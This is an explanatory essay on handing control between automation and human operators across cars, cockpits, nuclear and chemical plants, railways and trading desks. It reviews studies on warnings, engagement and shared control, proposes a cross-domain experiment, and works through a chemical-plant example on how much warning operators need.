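Drivers respond sooner to sound or vibration than to a light alone, and Papadimitriou and colleagues rate this finding as potentially transferable. In an experiment they describe, 32 experienced pilots switched between automated and manual work and found visual warnings more mentally demanding than sound or a combination of the two. The best design also depended on the display's location and on who started the switch, so the experiment does not support using one kind of warning in every cockpit.

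Adding a warning through another sense, such as hearing, helps someone who has not noticed a problem, but does little for someone who has noticed the warning and does not believe it, or who cannot tell which of many alarms matters. The Air France crew heard a stall warning for 54 seconds. Investigators of a 1987 train accident near Baltimore suggested that the drivers had ignored both visual and audible warnings in the cab. In a control room with hundreds of alarms, one more sound could make matters worse. On a trading desk, a sound would probably have worked better than Knight's emails, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

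### Keep the person engaged

The most disputed question here is whether professionals lose awareness as much as students do. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Software helped the crews carry out procedures, at levels ranging from manual to highly automated. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes recovery from a failure worse, has little to offer designers of complex systems.

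Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the lumberjack effect, which they had helped to establish. They object that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the software, which kept helping the operators. The awareness test also required operators to identify which measurements were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

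The first objection is decisive for anyone designing a handover, because the experiment did not include one. It shows that experts can manage a plant fault alongside working automation, but not that they could take over from automation that had stopped. Wickens and colleagues accept that their evidence came mostly from laboratories and say that whether the effect extends to real workplaces is an open issue. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, reports that expert operators in a complex simulation did show some of the effects found in laboratories.

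People can stay engaged without controlling a system manually. Airline pilots plan the route before they fly it and can then check the autopilot against the plan, according to *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling* (Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues, 2017). The study is based on interviews with only three pilots, but the habit would suit a plant operator about to change a product or a trader about to start a program. Traders cannot follow thousands of orders, but they can predict what the firm should hold in an hour and investigate if its holdings differ.

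Displays that show operators what automation is doing may also help, depending on what the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment found no such benefit when the automation carried out procedures by itself.

### Blend control gradually

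Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested handovers in which the car and the driver shared control during the switch. Sharing control improved safety overall among 32 drivers in a simulator. When the car ahead braked suddenly, however, sharing control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. An average improvement may therefore hide drivers for whom shared control makes an emergency harder.

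Blending might help a pilot who has to get used to heavy controls, though Banks and colleagues could cite only one notable aviation study of shared control. It suits a valve badly, because it is safe only while the automation's commands are sound. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor reads too high, so the controller commands the steam valve to 20% open, while an operator who has spotted the fault wants 60%. Halfway through a gradual handover, the valve is 40% open, and the operator gets only half the correction.

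Bumpless transfer already prevents the valve from jumping. If operators need a gradual handover, the system can give them one loop at a time, with each loop clearly controlled by either the operator or the system. A trading firm can likewise restart or stop its programs one by one.

### Provide a fallback that needs no person

Other fields offer more lessons about automatic stopping than they can take from driving. Industrial plants had automatic shutdowns and exchanges had automatic trading halts long before Level 3 cars could stop themselves. On railways, automatic train protection has reduced the driver's role in emergencies so much that Papadimitriou and colleagues found no studies devoted to handovers to train drivers.

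The principle applies everywhere, but designers in each field have to find their own safe state and check how long it lasts.

### The missing experiment

No known study measures comparable handovers in two fields. Papadimitriou's group compared separate studies, so a difference between drivers and ship's officers could come from the people, the task or the way researchers timed them. This question fits a category in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on EXCROSS, a European project on sharing safety research between kinds of transport. The category covers solutions that researchers can find only by considering several kinds of transport together.

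A useful experiment would randomly assign beginners to a simulated car or a simplified simulated plant and train them until they could run it by hand to a similar standard. The automation would then reach its limit once, unexpectedly. Some people would get 10 seconds' notice. Others would get notice proportional to the time between disengagement and the danger point, for example twice that time. If that time were 5 seconds in the car and 5 minutes in the plant, both groups of drivers would get 10 seconds' notice, while one plant group would get 10 seconds and the other 10 minutes.

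If people need the same number of seconds' notice in both fields, 10 seconds should work about equally well in both simulators. If they need notice in proportion to the speed of the process, the groups given proportional notice should perform about equally well instead. To test loss of awareness, the researchers could have half of each group control the process by hand until shortly before the automation fails, while the other half only watches.

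Researchers would need about 62 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 70% to 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding it. That is too many for experiments with professional crews. The NRC has already run three large experiments to work out how to use beginners for common control-room tasks, so the method is feasible. A smaller group of professionals could then show whether they follow the same pattern. A cheaper first step would be to run one simulated plant at two speeds.

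### A ten-second warning in a chemical plant

Suppose a plant installs a learning controller on a distillation column. The controller estimates its own uncertainty, and the supplier proposes that when the estimate exceeds a set level, the controller should sound a warning and disengage 10 seconds later, "as in a Level 3 car".

The proposal copies the 10-second figure but omits what makes it safe in a Level 3 car, which keeps driving during those 10 seconds and then stops itself if the driver has not taken over. The driver is also in the seat and can see the road, whereas the operator may be dealing with another unit and has to work out what the column is doing.

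Suppose that in drills, 99% of the plant's operators take the right action within 6 minutes of the alarm, and that the column needs another 3 minutes to respond. The column must then stay within its limits for 9 minutes after the alarm. If the temperature is 6 degrees below its limit when the controller disengages, the notice required depends on how fast it rises:

| Rise after disengagement | Time to the limit | Notice needed before disengagement |
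|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees a minute | 12 minutes | None |
| 1 degree a minute | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6 degrees a minute | 1 minute | 8 minutes |

Ten seconds is unnecessary in the first case and far too short in the other two. The learning controller is also unlikely to predict 8 minutes ahead that it will meet a situation it cannot handle.

The plant should therefore reject the car's 10-second figure but copy the rest of its arrangement. When the uncertainty passes the threshold, a conventional controller should take over at once, without a sudden change in output, and keep the column steady while the operator finds out what is wrong. The alarm should give the cause and the first action, and should call a second person if nobody answers. If no conventional controller can keep this column steady for 9 minutes, the system should move to a safe setting that engineers have tested, or shut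 the column down.

A learning controller can also be wrong while reporting low uncertainty, and then the supplier's warning would not sound, so an independent check on temperatures and flows must be able to trigger the same switch. Engineers might add a display of what the learning controller is doing, but they should test it with operators first, given the third experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson.

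The plant also needs to repeat its drills with the new controller, because there is a lack of experiments on operators who take over from learning controllers. A few dozen drills cannot prove that operators are reliable, so the automatic shutdown must work whether or not anyone answers the alarm.
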